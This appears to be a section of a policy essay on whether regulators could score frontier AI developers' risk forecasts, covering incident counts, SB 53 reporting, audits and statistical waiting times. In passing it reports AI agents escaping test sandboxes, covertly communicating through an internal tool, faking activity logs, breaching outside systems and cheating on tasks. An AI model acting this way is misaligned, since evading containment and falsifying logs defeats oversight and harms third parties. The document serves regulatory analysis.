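The banking and earthquake tests were also unreliable when they treated related events as independent. Supervisors and researchers in these fields use more common events where they can, and under both the Basel zones and hospital appraisals, people examine a poor result before deciding what it means. An AI regulator could copy these practices but would face three further difficulties.

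Unlike banking and surgery, frontier AI has only a few developers. The bank study covered 45 banks, and the normal death rate for colon cancer surgery is based on the results of hundreds of surgeons. If a regulator calculated a normal incident rate from six developers, one unusual developer could distort it. But the regulator could examine each developer much more closely than a health service can examine each of 742 surgeons.

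AI also changes faster than geological faults do. Faults change so slowly that earthquakes from a century ago can improve a forecast for the next decade. A developer's ten-year record could show whether it tends to understate risks, but most of the incidents would involve models it no longer uses.

Finally, there is no long record of AI losses. The organizers of the Italian experiment could test forecasts on earthquakes since 1901, and even the bank researchers had eight years of data. An AI regulator would have to set its first limits with less data than either group had.

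## How many scorable events frontier AI developers produce

Most examples so far assumed 0.5 expected events per developer per year. The public record for 2026 supports rates from about 0.1 to more than 10, depending on what counts as an event. The most frequent events are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Incidents that the law covers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, offers one definition of which developers would be scored. It applies to companies whose models exceed a computing threshold, and the cut-off for a "large" developer is $500 million in revenue (MultiState, 2025), but it doesn't name the companies. Four developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) had models that broke into outside systems in 2026, and the December 2025 review of safety frameworks covered 12 companies, so the number is probably between four and 12. The calculations below use six, as before.

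SB 53 also defines the incidents that developers must report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds dangerously deceptive behavior by a model outside an evaluation. A regulator could easily turn these definitions into yes-or-no questions, but few events would meet them.

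In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's SB 53. It would not have triggered one in Illinois or New York either, according to AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered it. Whether even the year's best-known incident counts as an event can therefore depend on how a law is worded.

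Official counts are not yet much help. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the office will start publishing anonymized yearly totals in 2027. Those totals would allow a test of the industry as a whole but not of any one developer. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they miss unnoticed breaches.

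The low estimate, 0.1 incidents a year per developer, therefore has to be an assumption. At that rate, six developers would have a 55% chance of going a year without an incident among them. At 0.5 a year each, the chance would be 5%. None of the known breaches from 2026 qualified under SB 53. That fits the lower rate better, although there may be confidential reports.

### Breaches that developers disclosed

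On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026), Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, in which a model accessed outside systems without authorization, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

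Irregular's tests also led to breaches by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Adding the Hugging Face attack and a German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked in May gives about nine known breaches in 2026, or 1.5 for each of six developers. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) counts Anthropic's first three breaches separately, but they had the same cause. Counting everything linked to Irregular's faulty set-up as one event leaves about four events, or 0.7 per developer. The middle estimate is therefore one event per developer per year.

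That count may be too low. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges further attacks by the company's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information.

One question, written in January 2026, could have covered all nine breaches: "Will one of this developer's models gain unauthorized access to another organization's computers this quarter?" Someone could plausibly have thought to ask it, since OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for years. Answering it would have been harder, because two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure did not know that its models had got in. Without the transcript review, a judge would have wrongly ruled "No." A regulator would need to require such reviews and keep questions open long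 enough for developers to finish the reviews.

### Misbehavior during testing

Milder events are more frequent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior from the previous six months. That pace would give 12 reports a year, which is the high estimate.

Few of these reports could have been written as forecasting questions, because it is hard to specify unexpected behavior before anyone has seen it. OpenAI could instead forecast the number of reports. But the framework is voluntary, so the company could make its forecast come true by choosing what to report. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues, which could also raise the count even if the models' behavior doesn't change.

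The true number of such events may be much higher. In a complaint, the California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not state the period this figure covers, so it does not provide a yearly rate. A regulator would also have to define "losing control" before a developer could forecast it.

### Years needed at these rates

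The table shows the waiting times for one developer under each of the three estimates, using the earlier requirement of 3.0, 9.1 and 18.1 expected events for k = 10, 3 and 2. These times assume independent events, a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and 80% power.

| Events counted | Expected events a year | k = 10 | k = 3 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that SB 53 covers | 0.1 | 30 years | 91 years | 181 years |
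| Breaches of outside systems | 1 | 3 years | 9 years | 18 years |
| Misbehavior that the developer reports | 12 | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |

The middle estimate is based on a single year. Four independent events across the industry are consistent with a true average of about one to ten a year (the 95% confidence interval for a Poisson count of four). Within that range, exposing one developer with k = 3 could take from 5 to 50 years.

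The rate may also change. After its first disclosure, Anthropic suspended all cybersecurity tests that could reach the public internet, which removes one source of breaches. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as AI improves. With so little history, an honest developer's forecast for 2027 could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

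One of two further problems with the high estimate is that a single episode can produce several events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had turned an internal software tool into a message board and then used a flaw in it to reach the internet. They also faked parts of their activity logs. Questions about covert communication, escape, falsified logs and attacks on outsiders would all have resolved "Yes", but together they would have provided little more evidence about OpenAI's forecasting than one question would.

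The other problem is incomplete disclosure. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of disclosing only 28 of at least 80 incidents. Disclosing about a third of incidents would hide a bias of k = 3, as in the earlier example of unrecorded near misses.

OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it points to the technical report it published, an independent report it commissioned and its new disclosure framework. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If that is right, a regulator that scored developers on disclosed incidents would penalize the most open ones.

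### Forecasts that a regulator could score

Developers have disclosed incidents, but none of the 12 companies in the December 2025 review had published risk probabilities. SB 53 does not require companies to publish them.

The law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential portal for these summaries. If the state also asked for the probabilities of a few precursor events in each summary, six developers would provide 24 sets of forecasts a year.

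*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 outside experts about 24 types of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if companies and governments continued as usual. Examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave all 24 more than a 5% chance.

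Taken at face value, the business-as-usual figures add up to at least 2.1 expected catastrophes in five years. But the risks are far from independent. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could fall under two of the 24 types. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most 11%, so five years without one would count against the experts' estimates. It would also be hard to judge whether some catastrophes on the list, such as the collapse of democratic norms, had happened. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

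The closest thing to a scored record covers AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, expecting much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. "Optimistic" here means expecting fast progress rather than stating a low risk, though a company leader could do both.

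Todd's own forecast shows how large an honest error can be. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters and expected AI models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, about three times the forecast. Todd was well informed and had no obvious reason to understate progress, yet was wrong by about the same factor as a developer with k = 3, although a benchmark score is not a probability.

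Many of the questions in such a record depend on one trend. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Anyone who underestimated how fast models would improve was likely to get both revenue and benchmark scores wrong. If the errors on N questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions provide as much evidence about a forecaster's average error as

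N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth about 1.9, and no number of questions can be worth more than two. Todd's record is good evidence that most forecasters underestimated this particular period. It is weak evidence that company leaders are better forecasters, because someone who always predicts fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast.

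### Measurements and audits

Tests of model behavior give results much sooner. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If runs are independent, ten runs of each model would usually be enough to tell those two apart. It would take about 580 runs of each to tell Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) from Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%).

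These figures compare how models behave and don't measure how honest their developers are. The developer of a model that cheats in most runs could have forecast more accurately than the developer of a model that rarely cheats, if the first predicted its model's cheating rate exactly and the second predicted no cheating at all.

A regulator could connect the two by asking each developer to forecast its next model's cheating rate before the test. Suppose an honest developer's forecasts typically miss by a factor of three in either direction. A developer that also divided every forecast by three would have an 80% chance of failing a standard statistical test after about eight releases. At four releases a year, that would take two years, compared with nine years for breaches. This assumes that errors on successive models are independent and that the developer can't train its models to behave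 well in the scenarios it knows about. The result would apply only to forecasts of cheating, unless the developer's bias was the same for other risks.

An audit can find an understatement without waiting for an incident. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August and concluded that the report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment, which they wouldn't have to do with a public count of incidents.

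Auditors also depend on what a developer lets them see. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI conceded in its own report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios. A regulator would need the power to demand evidence of what a company knew and when, because that evidence could distinguish a mistaken forecast from a dishonest one.

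### Whether anyone can demonstrate skill at forecasting rare risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that no track record can show skill at forecasting a risk as rare as AI extinction. They point to the lack of comparable events, the long wait for outcomes, and how little a score changes when someone overstates a tiny risk.

They illustrate the effect on scores with two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. Each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or around a trillion under the Brier score, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

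These numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck with ordinary events outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%. The perfect forecaster would then have about a 95% chance of winning after roughly 100,000 questions under either score. Only about 1,000 of those questions would concern rare events, about five of which would happen. A regulator that asked only the rare questions, at ten a year, would still need a century. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about the practical difficulty, though not about its scale.

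Their example is about overstating a risk. Their description of scores as "extremely sensitive" to understating one is true only of forecasts at or near zero. With k = 3, an honest forecaster needs about 17 expected events to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than an optimistic one, even when both answer the same questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave underestimates aside because they think people who use high estimates to justify restrictions on AI should bear the burden of proof. They add that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone based restrictive policies on them. Under a proposal like Abaluck's, a low forecast would allow development to continue. Whether the developer should have to justify that forecast is a political question about the burden of proof, and scoring can't settle it.

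Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the risk of an impact larger than any on record. Earthquakes follow a similar law, but AI researchers know of no equivalent that links breaches to catastrophes.

They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results, because these resolve often enough to measure forecasters' skill. But they warn that a precisely defined question can fail to measure what matters. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as performance on graduate exams. A question about "unauthorized access" has a similar weakness, since a model that guessed a weak password would count the same as hundreds of agents attacking a company for two and a half days.

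The law professor Matthew Tokson replied on the legal site Lawfare in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Tokson argues that governments don't need precise probabilities before they act, and have regulated pandemic and climate risks without them. When a technology might cause a catastrophe, Tokson favors a "maximin" approach, choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. Tokson does not claim that track records can demonstrate skill at forecasting extinction.

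This is a good answer to the claim that unreliable probabilities justify inaction, but it is less helpful for a scheme that relies on probabilities. Maximin requires only that the chance of catastrophe is not trivial, so a developer that stated 2% and one that stated 6% would face the same rules. A regulator would then have little reason to find out which figure was right.

Tokson also argues that forecasters can break extinction risk into parts with historical precedents. They could estimate the chances that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that it does not share human goals, and that a more capable species wipes out a less capable one, then multiply them. Some of these parts are easier to check than extinction itself, since AI systems already act against their developers' wishes often enough to count. But multiplying the estimates compounds small errors. If a developer understated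 each of the three parts by a factor of 1.44, its final figure would be about a third of what it should be. Detecting a bias of that size in any one part would take about 55 expected events, or 55 years at one event a year.
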